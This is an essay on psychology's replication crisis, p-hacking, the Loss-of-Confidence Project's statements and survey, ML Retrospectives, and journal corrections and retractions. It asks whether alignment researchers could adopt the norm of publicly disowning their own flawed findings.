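# Self-correction norms from psychology's replication crisis as a model for alignment researchers

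## The replication crisis and the idea of correcting oneself

The replication crisis began in psychology in the early 2010s, when researchers repeated many of the field's published experiments and often failed to get the same results. Economics and biomedicine have had similar trouble, but psychology stands out for how much it changed in response. Psychologists began to share their data, register their plans before running studies, and publish negative results. Some also proposed a more personal norm, that scientists should say publicly when they no longer believe their own findings. Whether this norm would suit AI alignment research, a younger field that works partly on machines nobody has built yet, depends on how well it has worked in psychology and how similar the two fields are.

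### Repeating the experiments

A replication tests the same question as an earlier study, using new data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) distinguishes it from two weaker checks that use the original data. Reproduction means running the same analysis again, and a robustness check means running a different but equally reasonable one. A study can pass both and still fail to replicate, because the original result may have been a fluke of the sample.

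Most psychology papers rest their claims on the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as striking as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) is the best-known measurement of the problem. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three major psychology journals. Before running each replication, they asked the original researchers for materials and comments on the plan, and registered the plan publicly. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications had large enough samples that about 89 of those 97 results should have been statistically significant again if every original effect was real and as large as reported. Only 35 were, or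 36%. The average effect also fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications, on the correlation scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Effects replicated less often in social psychology (14 of 55) than in cognitive psychology (21 of 42). The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the experience or expertise of the original or replication team, so an author's reputation was little help in judging which findings would hold up.

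A replication can fail even when the original finding is true, so the 36% doesn't measure the share of psychology that is true. The new team may be unlucky in its sample, make mistakes, or work in a setting that differs from the original in a way nobody realised was important. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. When the Open Science Collaboration asked its replication teams whether they had got the original result, 39% said yes. When it pooled each original study with its replication, 68% of the combined effects were significant, though pooling carries over any bias in the original.

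SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, published newer and broader figures in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. The results replicated for 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims. In psychology alone, 49.0% of 58 papers replicated. The median correlation dropped from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the differences between people to about 1%.

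Psychology's 49% is higher than the 36% of 2015, but this is weak evidence of progress because the two projects drew on different journals and chose their studies differently. Tyner and colleagues also found no significant trend by year of publication within their sample. They scored their results by 13 measures of success, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined those measures and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a definite verdict. The evidence for the shrinkage is stronger. When López-Nicolás used methods that correct for bias in the original to combine each pair of studies, the estimates were much closer to the replication.

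The papers discussed so far are at least eight years old, and the field has changed since. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, analyzed 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024 and found that the typical study now reports markedly stronger p-values. But mistakes are still common. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that 67 teams reran the analyses of 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in one leading journal. They found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most of these were minor, but in roughly a quarter of all the articles, at least one problem could have affected the estimates or their interpretation.

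### How a false finding gets a good p-value

A literature can fill with findings that do not replicate because of small samples, poor measurements and journals' preference for positive results. Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the claims in a subsample of their papers were statistically significant. Another cause, and the most relevant to self-correction, is p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance, with or without any intent to mislead.

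Suppose there is no real effect and a researcher runs five independent tests, each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.774 = 0.226, or about 23%. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, give the general formula, 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ for k independent tests at level α. With ten tests at the 5% level, the chance is about 40%. If the researcher then reports only the test that found an effect, readers see one result with an apparent error rate of 5%.

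Real analyses usually overlap because they draw on the same participants, so running several of them raises the false-positive rate less than running independent tests would. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated a researcher who measures two related outcomes and tests each of them and then their average. The false-positive rate was 9.5%, compared with about 14% for three independent tests. When the researcher could also add ten participants per group if the first result wasn't significant, choose whether to control for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions, 61% of the simulations produced a significant result from pure noise. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated researchers who choose among several outcome measures and found that sample size made little difference to the false-positive rate.

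Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with an experiment. They had 20 undergraduates listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After the researchers adjusted for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The participants were real and the statistics legitimate, but the conclusion that a song had changed people's age was impossible.

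Researchers can do all of this without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues' explanation is that there is often no single right way to analyse the data, and a person who hopes for a result will find good reasons for the choice that produces it. In roughly 30 articles they reviewed, the cutoff for discarding reaction times as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some articles used a different kind of rule. Any of these might be defensible. SCORE has since shown how much defensible choices can change the result. According to the Center for Open Science, SCORE's organisers gave at least five independent analysts the data behind each of 100 papers, and only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, although 74% reached the same broad conclusion.

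### Who does the correcting

When researchers run five tests and report only one, reviewers cannot tell from the paper that the other four were run. A failed replication years later will suggest that something went wrong without showing what, though the original researchers may well know. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) builds on this difference in knowledge to divide scientific self-correction into two kinds.

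When people call science self-correcting, they usually mean collective self-correction. Reviewers catch mistakes before publication, critics write commentaries, other laboratories attempt replications, and the field gradually drops what does not hold up, whatever the original authors do. In individual self-correction, authors publicly point out errors in, or doubts about, their own earlier work. They may do so in a later article, on a personal website, or through a retraction, the formal withdrawal of a paper. Rohrer and colleagues argue that authors have information, such as which analyses they tried and which measures they left out, that an outsider could recover only with great effort, if at all. They do not think this gives authors special authority over what their findings mean.

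In a correction that drew wide attention in 2016, the social psychologist Dana Carney posted a statement saying that she no longer believed in the effects of "power posing". She had co-written a well-known study of the idea that holding an expansive posture changes people's feelings, behavior and even hormone levels. As the APS Observer's *On the Right Side of Being Wrong* recounts, she cited small effects, a tiny sample and p-hacking. Her example led Rohrer and others to start the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to submit similar statements about their own work.

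Carney was admitting to mistakes. People also revise their beliefs without having made any, and the two are easy to confuse. An error is something that was wrong when the author did it, such as miscoding a column or using a test unsuited to the data. A change of mind may come from discovering an error or from evidence that did not exist before. A researcher who drew a sensible conclusion from the data of 2010 and a different one from the data of 2020 has changed position without necessarily having made an error. The organisers of the Loss-of-Confidence Project applied this distinction in their entry rules. They accepted only authors who took responsibility for a theoretical or methodological problem in their own study, and rejected those who had lost confidence merely because other laboratories could not replicate the result. They wanted the cases where they expected the stigma to be greatest.

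Even so, one of the statements they accepted is a borderline case. Thomas Zentall and a co-author had found that pigeons were indifferent between a guaranteed reward and a gamble that paid off half the time, with a signal announcing the outcome. They attributed this to the value the birds placed on the signal for food. In a later experiment with longer training, the pigeons preferred the gamble, and Zentall concluded that the first explanation had left out a mechanism, the contrast between what a bird expects and what it gets. In his statement, Zentall calls the omission an error. It could as fairly be called ordinary progress, and Rohrer and colleagues note that the case may be the closest of the 13 to the textbook picture of how science advances. In a field that runs few experiments, more of the revisions are likely to be ambiguous in this way.

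### Alignment research and the argument for borrowing the norm

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including theory about systems that do not yet exist. Definitions vary, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", and focuses on behaviour because scientists understand little about what goals, if any, today's systems have. The work ranges from experiments on current language models to formal theories of agency and decision-making, two of the strands in a literature survey that *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises. Some of it is published as conference and workshop papers, but much appears in preprints, technical reports from companies and other research organisations, and posts on sites such as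 the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is typical in mixing preprints with forum posts and an organisation's blog, and it credits a 2019 post on the discussion site LessWrong with coining a technical term. The team planning a peer-reviewed journal for the field describes the informal review of such work, in *an alignment journal features and policies*, as very fast but very uneven, with deep expert scrutiny often reserved for the most popular pieces. The team announced its plans for the journal only in March 2026, in *An Alignment Journal*.

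The argument for bringing psychology's norm into alignment research has five premises, which together are meant to show that researchers should publish their errors and changes of mind more often than they otherwise would.

1. Authors privately know of errors in their own published work. Some of what is wrong with a literature is already known to the people who wrote it, and has not reached their readers.
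2. Publishing those errors helps the field. Other researchers save effort or reach better conclusions, beyond what critics and replicators would have achieved without the authors' help.
3. Usable forms for publishing them exist. An author who wants to correct the record can do so in some recognised way, in proportion to how serious the problem is.
4. Admitting an error costs less than authors fear. Colleagues and the public think no worse of the person who admits it, or not by as much as that person expects.
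5. Alignment research is similar enough to psychology for the lesson to hold, despite its different ways of publishing and the shortage of experiments that could show an author to be wrong.

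## Losing confidence in one's own published finding

The first premise is that authors privately know of errors in their published work. This is hard to check because private knowledge does not appear in the literature. The most direct evidence comes from the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which grew out of Dana Carney's statement on power posing.

Carney posted the statement on September 25, 2016. Six years earlier, she and her co-authors Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had reported that people who took up dominant postures had more testosterone, less of the stress hormone cortisol, and a greater willingness to take risks. Cuddy's TED talk on the subject later drew tens of millions of views. Morris recounts in *‘Power Poses’ Researcher Dana Carney Now Says Effects are “Undeniably” False* (2016) that by 2015 another team had tested four times as many people and found no effect on hormones or behavior.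 Carney wrote that she now considered further research on the topic "a waste of time and resources".

Dana Carney lost confidence in her power pose finding partly because the study had a tiny sample, p-hacking, and some participants who knew more about the experiment than they should have. The effect also kept failing to appear in other people's data, and she stressed this second reason in Retraction Watch's *Yes, "power pose" study is flawed, but shouldn't be retracted* (2016). She said the data were real, the methods were acceptable at the time, and she changed her mind as the evidence mounted. She did not want the paper retracted, and the journal's editor had no plans to retract it. She had already acted on her doubts when she reviewed the 2015 study that contradicted her own, recommending its publication and signing her review.

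Cuddy did not follow her. Although now agnostic about the effects on hormones, Cuddy maintained that expansive postures make people feel more powerful. One author can lose confidence in a paper while a coauthor does not, so readers who have heard from only one may not know what the others think.

### The entry rules

Carney's statement set off a discussion in a Facebook group for psychologists, and two of them, Tal Yarkoni and Christopher Chabris, started a project to collect more like it. Julia Rohrer took over its management in 2017, and the project began accepting submissions through a website that December. Rohrer and colleagues set four conditions for a statement:

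1. The study was an empirical report of a novel finding.
2. The author had lost confidence in its main result.
3. The loss of confidence came mainly from theoretical or methodological problems with the design or analysis.
4. The author took responsibility for those problems.

The third condition excluded authors whose only reason for losing confidence was a failed replication. Such authors can drop a finding without admitting a mistake, since the first result may just have been bad luck.

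This condition is hard to apply because it depends on which of an author's reasons mattered most, and many people look for flaws in an old study only after someone fails to replicate it. Carney reported many flaws, but judging by what she told Retraction Watch, the failed replications mattered more to her. Her statement inspired the project, but a strict reading of the project's rules might have excluded it.

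The fourth condition stopped people from using the project to denounce colleagues. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Loss-of-Confidence Project Aims to Foster Culture of Self-Correction in the Scientific Record*, the organisers did not want a whistleblowing system. They also restricted the project to psychology because they lacked the expertise to judge statements from other fields, but said anyone was welcome to start a similar project there. Rohrer notes in *The Loss-of-Confidence Project*, an undated set of slides, that every submitter gained a publication by becoming a co-author of the resulting article.

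### Thirteen statements

By July 2018 the organisers had statements about only six studies. They posted a preprint, reopened submissions, and received seven more. Rohrer and colleagues sort the problems into methodological errors (five statements), invalid inferences (four) and p-hacking (seven). In an invalid inference, the result may be real but does not show what the original article claimed. The counts total more than 13 because some statements fall under two headings. Rohrer and colleagues name only three of the four invalid inferences, so the table labels only those three.

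| Statement by | Published claim | What went wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsson | A new test measures mixed stereotypes, such as lawyers being competent but cold (2010) | The two studies tested different hypotheses, and two measures went unreported | Method; p-hacking |
| Chabris | The right half of the brain matters more for chess skill (1992) | He tried several rules for discarding outliers and kept a favourable one | p-hacking |
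| Heyman | Three types of word pair can separate two processes in word recognition (2015) | The word pairs also differed in other ways | Inference |
| Jones and DeBruine | Women prefer attractive makeup more when their testosterone is high (2015) | Misspecified statistical model | Method |
| Lucas | Extraverts enjoy pleasant situations, whether or not these are social (2001) | Small samples, and a result that depended on whom he excluded | p-hacking |
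| Schmukle | Men's finger lengths correlate with their implicit gender self-concept (2007) | He reported one of four possible correlations | p-hacking |
| Silberzahn and Uhlmann | Germans with noble-sounding surnames are more often managers (2013) | Inadequate control for how common a name is | Method |
| Strand | A pulsing circle makes speech less effortful to follow (2018) | Programming error | Method |
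| Vazire | People know some of their own traits better than their peers do, and others worse (2010) | Selective reporting | p-hacking |
| Willén | An evaluation of Swedish courts' criteria for credibility (2012) | She knew which accounts were true when she coded them, and formalised her hypotheses after collecting the data | p-hacking |
| Witt | Squeezing a ball alters how a tool affects perceived distance (2008) | She treated repeated estimates by the same person as independent | Method |
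| Yarkoni | Prefrontal brain activity predicts decisions (2005) | Arbitrary analysis choices and a naive theory | Inference; p-hacking |
| Zentall | The value of a food signal explains pigeons' choices (2016) | He left out a second mechanism | Inference |

Simine Vazire's article was by far the most cited of the 13, with 740 of their 1,559 citations. In it, she proposed that people judge themselves more accurately than their peers do on traits that are hard to observe and not especially good or bad to have, while peers do better on traits that are easy to observe and seen as clearly good or bad. Vazire says she ran many more analyses than she reported and picked the results that made this contrast most striking. She came up with the explanation after seeing the pattern.

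Vazire had selected her results to fit a story, but most of them were not statistically significant, so by her own account she did not quite succeed in p-hacking in the strict sense. This would also have made the problem hard to spot, since a suspicious reader might look for a run of p-values just under 0.05. Because data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also serve as an independent test of it, her statement removes much of the reason for believing the model, though it does not show that the model is false.

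The numbers in Stefan Schmukle's statement show how much such a selection can matter. He had two versions of a reaction-time test of how masculine or feminine people implicitly consider themselves, and two ways of measuring the ratio of index finger to ring finger. For men, only one of the four combinations gave a significant correlation (r = 0.36, p = 0.02), and he published that one. He had respectable reasons for preferring it, such as that two raters had measured the scanned hands. A crude correction for multiple testing multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.08, above the usual threshold. The correction is somewhat too strict because the measures overlapped, but Schmukle now thinks the correlation is very likely a false positive.

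Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had far more data, over 200,000 observations of German professionals. They reported that people with surnames like Kaiser ("emperor") and König ("king") worked as managers more often than people called Koch ("cook") or Bauer ("farmer"). They controlled for how common each name was, but assumed a straight-line relationship between that and working as a manager. Uri Simonsohn, one of the researchers behind the Beatles experiment, reanalysed an expanded version of the data and found that the relationship was curved. A straight line misses part of a curved relationship, which can then look like an effect of something else, in this case the name's meaning. When Simonsohn matched the noble names with comparable ordinary ones, the difference disappeared.

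Silberzahn and Uhlmann joined Simonsohn in publishing the new result in 2014. Their statement is an honourable example of accepting criticism, but it is not evidence for the first premise, because they had not been keeping a known error to themselves. An outsider found it, and the correction had been public for years when the project began. Jones and DeBruine had likewise learned of their mistake from a colleague and had asked their journal for a retraction. The p-hacking statements are better evidence, since in most of those cases only the authors and their collaborators could have known what they had tried.

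Tal Yarkoni made errors in both analysis and interpretation. His brain-imaging study reported correlations of up to about 0.75 between activity in the right prefrontal cortex and people's choices, which would account for more than half of the differences between participants. He now says that he p-hacked considerably, for instance by choosing essentially arbitrary analysis thresholds. He also took his estimates at face value despite the "winner's curse". In a small study, only large estimates can reach significance, so significant estimates are usually too large.

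A bigger study with a fixed analysis plan would have solved both problems. But Yarkoni adds that his theoretical explanations were "ludicrous in their simplicity and naivete", and that readers would have learned essentially nothing from the results even if the statistics had been sound. No replication could have exposed this, and a successful one might have made the theory look better than it was. Yarkoni's statement may be the most relevant of the 13 for alignment research, where much of the published work is argument.

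All seven p-hacking statements concern articles from 2012 or earlier, although the set includes five more recent articles. With so few cases, this could be chance. Researchers may also have p-hacked less after Simmons and colleagues publicised the problem in 2011, or they may find it easier to confess to something that was normal at the time. The last explanation fits the advice of Rebecca Willén, who wrote one of the statements. Smithsonian magazine reports that she urged her colleagues to disclose now, because disclosures would be more likely to harm a career once this phase had passed.

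However, researchers could not always plead ignorance. Chabris recalls that in the early 1990s he and his co-author refused a reviewer's request for about ten additional analyses because so many tests would invalidate the p-values. Yet in the same article they had tried several rules for removing outliers and picked an uncommon one that favoured their hypothesis.

The authors also differ in what they have stopped believing. Silberzahn and Uhlmann consider their conclusion overturned. Chabris says only that his experiment does not support the claims about chess masters, which may still be true. Willén thinks one of her main findings is worth trying to replicate. So when an author loses confidence in a study, readers still need to ask whether the author thinks the claim is false or merely unproven.

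### Asking 316 scientists

Thirteen volunteers can't show how common such doubts are, so Rohrer and colleagues also asked scientists, in an anonymous online survey, whether they had ever lost confidence in one of their own published articles. Of the 316 who completed it, 139 said yes (44%), 132 said no (42%) and 45 were not sure (14%). Those who said yes then answered questions about the case for which they felt most responsible.

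Of the 139 respondents who had lost confidence in a finding, 78 attributed this to a mistake or shortcoming in the researchers' judgment, and 39 of those took primary responsibility for it. Those 39 were 28% of the respondents who had lost confidence and 12% of everyone surveyed. The 12% is the better estimate of how many people could have written a statement for the project, because it counts people who roughly met the entry rules.

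Another 28 respondents reported a mistake by the researchers but took little or no responsibility for it. Rohrer's slides quote a junior co-author who collected and cleaned the data, suspected that some of the results were "HARKed or hacked", and did little about it. (HARKing means presenting a hypothesis as if it had come before the results.) Authors may therefore privately know of a colleague's error, a kind of case that the project's fourth condition excluded.

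The most common reason for losing confidence, which 52% gave, was questionable research practices such as p-hacking and selective reporting. Only 24 of the 139 cases (17%) were on public record. Three of those involved a retraction or formal correction. In the other 21, the author had mentioned the doubt somewhere a reader of the original article could easily miss it, such as a later paper, a talk or a blog post.

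These figures come from a self-selected sample. The team advertised the survey on Twitter and through Facebook pages and mailing lists, many of them about psychological methods, social cognition or decision-making. Of the respondents, 37% worked in psychology departments and 43% named no department, so the survey is of little use for comparing fields. People who had lost confidence in their work had more reason to answer a survey about it, which probably inflates the 44%. The 17% may also be too high, if people who follow debates about research methods are more open than their colleagues. On the other hand, researchers who never re-examine their old papers would have honestly answered that they had not lost confidence in any of them.

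Private doubts would be rare only if the bias were enormous. Even if the true share of scientists who blame themselves for a flawed finding were a tenth of the survey's figure, it would still be about one in 80. Rohrer and colleagues make a similar calculation for articles. They assume that a third of the million or more articles published each year are empirical and that authors will lose confidence in 1% of those, which gives more than 3,000 a year. Their respondents gave much higher estimates, reporting lost confidence in over 10% of all their publications, or 7% counting only errors for which they took primary responsibility. The respondents made those estimates from memory, and few people keep a record of which of their papers they no longer believe.

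In the survey, 39 people blamed themselves for a flawed finding, while the project collected only 13 statements from all of psychology, although not all of the 39 were psychologists. Rohrer (2021) recalls in *A self-correcting fallacy* that almost everybody agreed the project was urgently needed, but very few submitted a statement. Getting the 13 took repeated requests over more than a year, and three of them came from people who were running the project or its survey (Chabris, Yarkoni and Uhlmann).

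Many psychologists may never have heard of the project, whose website had about 4,700 page views. But Rohrer and her colleagues think the shortfall also reflects a gap between what researchers approve of and what they do. Rohrer told Times Higher Education that it was "very much a norm that you defend your findings no matter what".

### Why people kept quiet

Respondents whose loss of confidence was not public could give several reasons for their silence.

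| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had not attracted much attention | 46% |
| Concern about hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No appropriate venue | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would perceive it | 24% |

The main reason for not going public, not being sure enough, counts against the first premise. Someone who is unsure does not clearly know of an error, so many of the silent cases are better described as suspicions. Finding out whether a suspicion is right takes work that brings little credit. One respondent had not found time to redo analyses "that I know are wrong", which suggests that even researchers who are confident of an error may wait until they can present something complete. Readers would often benefit from hearing about a suspicion anyway, provided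 that the author says how strong it is. Retractions and formal corrections are poorly suited to this because they are meant for established errors.

The second reason is often sensible, because correcting a paper that nobody uses has no benefit, although an obscure study can still be included in a review that averages many results. Concern for co-authors is harder to dismiss, as Carney and Cuddy's disagreement suggests. One author's public doubt pressures the others to defend or disown the work.

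Fear for one's reputation comes last. If that ranking is accurate, showing researchers that admission does little harm to their reputations, as the fourth premise holds, would remove only one of several obstacles, and not the most common one. But even in an anonymous survey, people may find it easier to say that they were unsure than that they were afraid, and a person can be both. In the comments in Rohrer's slides, one respondent wrote that disclosure "would hurt my career plans". Another, a doctoral student who needed published papers to graduate, described being pressed by a supervisor into questionable practices. The averages may hide a group of mostly junior researchers for whom the expected harm to their careers is the deciding factor.

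### Doubts that do not fit the definition

Some of the 45 respondents who answered "not sure" had never had much confidence in their article, so strictly speaking they had not lost it. Their readers were still at least as badly informed as the readers of someone who changed their mind later. A question about lost confidence is therefore likely to miss authors who published something they did not quite believe.

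Others had lost confidence in their theory but still believed in the effect. Whether this counts as losing confidence in a finding depends on the article's main claim. Tom Heyman's study of word recognition used pairs such as "panda" and "bear" to separate mental processes that begin when a person reads the first word from those that begin with the second. He now thinks the pairs differed in too many other ways to do this. The project accepted his statement because the separation was the study's main claim. Had the article claimed only that people respond faster to a word after reading a related one, the same problem might not have affected its main result.

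Some respondents had lost faith in the effect but still believed the theory. They may feel little urgency to speak up if they expect better evidence to prove them right. Others thought their result was right for the people they had tested but might not hold elsewhere. In that case, the doubtful claim may be one that the article only implied.

Rohrer and colleagues left these 45 people out of their later analyses because many skipped the follow-up questions and the answers of the rest were hard to interpret. That was reasonable, but the figures on responsibility and silence therefore describe only the clear cases. The share of respondents with some doubt about their published work ranges from 12%, counting only those who took primary responsibility for an error, to 58%, counting everyone who answered "yes" or "not sure". Researchers who publish mainly theory would probably produce more unclear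 cases. They would need a way to disclose which claim they doubt and how strongly, since a yes-or-no declaration about "the main result" would not fit.

### An imitation in machine learning

By 2019, machine learning, the parent discipline of much alignment research, had its own version in ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers could publish reflections on their own past papers. The site's *FAQ* describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project as "very related". Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, founded the site and explained the idea in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, which uses an example from Lowe's own work.

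In 2017 Lowe and several co-authors published ADEM, a neural network that scored the quality of replies in a conversation, and a leading conference gave the paper an award. Lowe had also tried ADEM on a second dataset, where it performed poorly, but blamed the way the data had been collected and left the test out of the paper. Other researchers later reported that ADEM did not work well on their data either, and a student found that it preferred short replies to long ones even when the short ones made no sense. Lowe admitted all this freely in conversation but hesitated to update the paper, because rigorous tests would have taken time and a stranger's spreadsheet seemed too informal to cite. Lowe had real evidence of a problem, yet faced much the same obstacle that most of the silent respondents in the survey described.

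ML Retrospectives asked for less than the psychologists had. Only an author of the original paper could write a retrospective, but it could take half an hour and did not have to report a mistake. It could instead describe a promising new use for the paper's method. This made contributing easier, but it also meant that a retrospective did not in itself indicate a problem with the original paper.

The organisers held a workshop at NeurIPS in 2019 and, according to ML Retrospectives' *Retrospectives @ICML 2020* (2020), another in July 2020. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) summarises the first. Participants complained that few formal venues accepted retrospectives, and some worried that admitting mistakes in print could hurt junior researchers' careers. They suggested that senior researchers go first, and that conferences approach best-paper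 winners, who would risk less by being candid. They also considered making retrospectives compulsory, but thought that authors might do the bare minimum and resent it.

The ML Retrospectives project seems to have lapsed soon afterwards. In 2025, its home page still advertised a workshop from 2020. The idea has continued in other forms. In 2021, researchers who work on computer systems for machine learning held a workshop for retrospectives and negative results, called *Journal of Opportunities, Unexpected limitations, Retrospectives, Negative results, and Experiences*. *Position*, a paper presented at NeurIPS in 2025, argues that machine learning conferences still have no robust process for correcting errors in accepted papers. It proposes a permanent track for refutations and critiques, where researchers could criticise their own work as well as other people's.

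## Retracting or amending one's own paper

In the Loss-of-Confidence survey, a quarter of the respondents who had kept their doubts private said they had no appropriate venue for sharing them. This somewhat weakens the third premise, that authors have usable ways to report their errors in print. Several ways do exist, and they differ mainly in what happens to the original article.

| Form | What happens to the original | Where it fits |
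|---|---|---|
| Correction | It stands, with a notice that fixes part of it | An error that leaves most of the paper sound |
| Retraction | It usually stays online, marked as withdrawn | Findings that nobody should rely on |
| Retraction with replacement | The journal withdraws it and publishes a corrected version | A serious honest error that the authors can repair |
| Retroactive disclosure statement | It stands unchanged, and the authors add what they left out | Unreported analyses or measures |
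| Versioned article | The authors update it, and old versions stay in an archive | Conclusions that change with new evidence |

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends retraction when clear evidence shows that the findings are unreliable. According to Lyon's *Forgive and forget*, this applies to honest error as well as misconduct. COPE suggests considering a correction when only a small part of the paper is wrong. However, STAT's *Mistakes Happen in Research But Corrections Often Don't* (2023) reports little consensus on how either process should work. Researchers quoted in Retraction Watch's *Barriers to retraction may impede correction of the literature* (2014) complain that journals sometimes publish only an erratum for a flaw that calls for retraction.

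Retraction with replacement is a newer option, which an international committee of medical journal editors added to its guidelines in December 2016 for cases of genuine error. Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing* describes a study that had reported burnout in nearly two-thirds of clinicians in end-of-life care. The authors later found an error that had greatly inflated the figure, and the journal retracted the article and replaced it. The replacement gave readers a better figure, which a plain retraction would not have done.

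None of these forms suits p-hacking well, because the author often can't tell whether the finding is false. Rebecca Willén, who wrote one of the 13 loss-of-confidence statements, proposed retroactive disclosure statements for this purpose. As Rohrer and colleagues summarise her argument, retracting papers for questionable practices would discourage authors from admitting to them, and readers might assume that the remaining papers were free of such practices, which are widespread. Willén wants every article to have a disclosure statement. Stefan Schmukle could have used one to report that he had tested four correlations and published one, without having to decide whether that correlation was real. Disclosure would therefore help with the most common reason for silence in the survey, which was not being sure enough.

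Few journals publish versioned articles, though the physics series *Living Reviews* lets authors update their review articles. Alignment researchers can usually revise a preprint or a forum post already, without asking an editor.

A correction of any form helps only the readers who find it. Silberzahn and Uhlmann corrected their finding about noble surnames in 2014, but a major German weekly cited the original uncritically in January 2018. The journalist published a correction within a month, after someone told her about the problem. Rohrer and colleagues recommend linking every reassessment closely to the original article, including in databases and search results.

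### Why retraction carries a stigma

About two-thirds of retractions result from misconduct, according to *Retraction Reactions* (2025), an American Scientist article by the founders of Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers. The other causes include honest errors, publishers' mistakes and legal problems. So someone who knows only that a colleague's paper was retracted would be right to think misconduct was the more likely cause.

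Other counts give different figures, partly because they define misconduct differently. The review *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* cites a study of 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002, in which 62% of the retractions were for unintentional errors and 27% for misconduct. Mole's *Do Innocent Errors Cause Most Retractions?* describes a study of nearly 4,500 articles retracted up to 2011, which also found that most retractions were not for research misconduct. But that study counted plagiarism and duplicate publication separately, and many people would call both misconduct.

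Recent estimates of the share of retractions due to honest error are lower. *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* put it at 16% of 2,906 retraction notices over 12 years. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, put it at about 20% in WPR's *More published research should be debunked and retracted watchdogs say*. He attributed much of the recent rise in retractions to paper mills, businesses that sell papers to researchers who need publications. If more fraudulent papers are getting caught, a retraction is more likely to indicate fraud, even if honest authors behave as before.

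A clear retraction notice could distinguish honest error from fraud, but many notices do not explain what happened. *Opening the black box of article retractions* surveyed authors who had retracted papers because of honest errors in handling data, and found that notices and other public sources were not enough to establish the causes. The cause these authors reported most often was inattention.

The stigma also sustains itself, because honest authors avoid retraction for fear of being associated with fraud, which keeps the share of fraud among retractions high. Editors also have reasons to avoid it, such as legal pressure and the fear that readers will question their judgment. Journals now retract about one in 500 articles, and the founders of Retraction Watch think the rate should be at least ten times higher.

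In 2016 Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, proposed a separate category for honest errors, called "self-retraction." A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Poll* (2016) objected that people guilty of misconduct would be tempted to use it once caught. Editors could prevent this by reserving the label for authors who came forward before anyone complained, but that would exclude honest authors who learned of their mistake from a colleague. Matsubara (2025), in *A Personal Note on "Retraction Notes"*, asks only that the title of a notice indicate when the author requested the retraction. In 2018 Fanelli, John Ioannidis and Steven Goodman published a broader taxonomy of amendments, which includes five new formats, according to EASE's *A new taxonomy of retractions and corrections* (2018).

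### Authors who came forward

Julia Strand's study of the pulsing circle had many of the safeguards that reformers recommend. She and her co-authors had preregistered their analysis plan and shared their data and code. All 96 participants showed the effect, and a second university replicated it, but with the same faulty program. In the condition without the circle, the program started its clock before it presented the speech, which made those responses look slow. Strand recounts in *When Science Needs Self-Correcting* how a follow-up study then found that the circle slowed people down, and she traced the contradiction to her own code.

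Strand was under review for tenure at the time and held a federal grant based partly on the result. A former student was due to defend a master's thesis on it in two weeks. Strand briefly considered telling nobody, since she had struggled to find the bug herself and perhaps no one else ever would. The next day she told her co-authors, the journal, her funder and her college. She kept the grant and got tenure.

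Strand had expected a retraction, but the fault had delayed every response in one condition in the same way, so she could work out what the results would have been without it. Instead of retracting the old article, the journal published a new one with the opposite conclusion and linked it to the old one. Strand has asked the publisher to make the notice more prominent because it is "very easy to miss".

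Alyssa Smith's case had the opposite outcome. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) reports that Smith was in the last year of a doctorate and looking for a job when she found a small mathematical mistake in her paper on how attention spreads on social media. While correcting it, she discovered a fatal error in the code that had collected the data. She said her first instinct was to make sure that as few people as possible knew. Her new analysis supported the original findings, but so much had changed that the paper had to be retracted. She is now an assistant professor and has submitted a new version to the same journal.

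One journal retracted a paper whose findings seem to hold, while another did not retract a paper whose finding was backwards. A retraction is therefore an unreliable sign that a conclusion was false. Whether a paper is retracted also depends on how much the authors would have to rewrite and which other forms of correction the journal offers.

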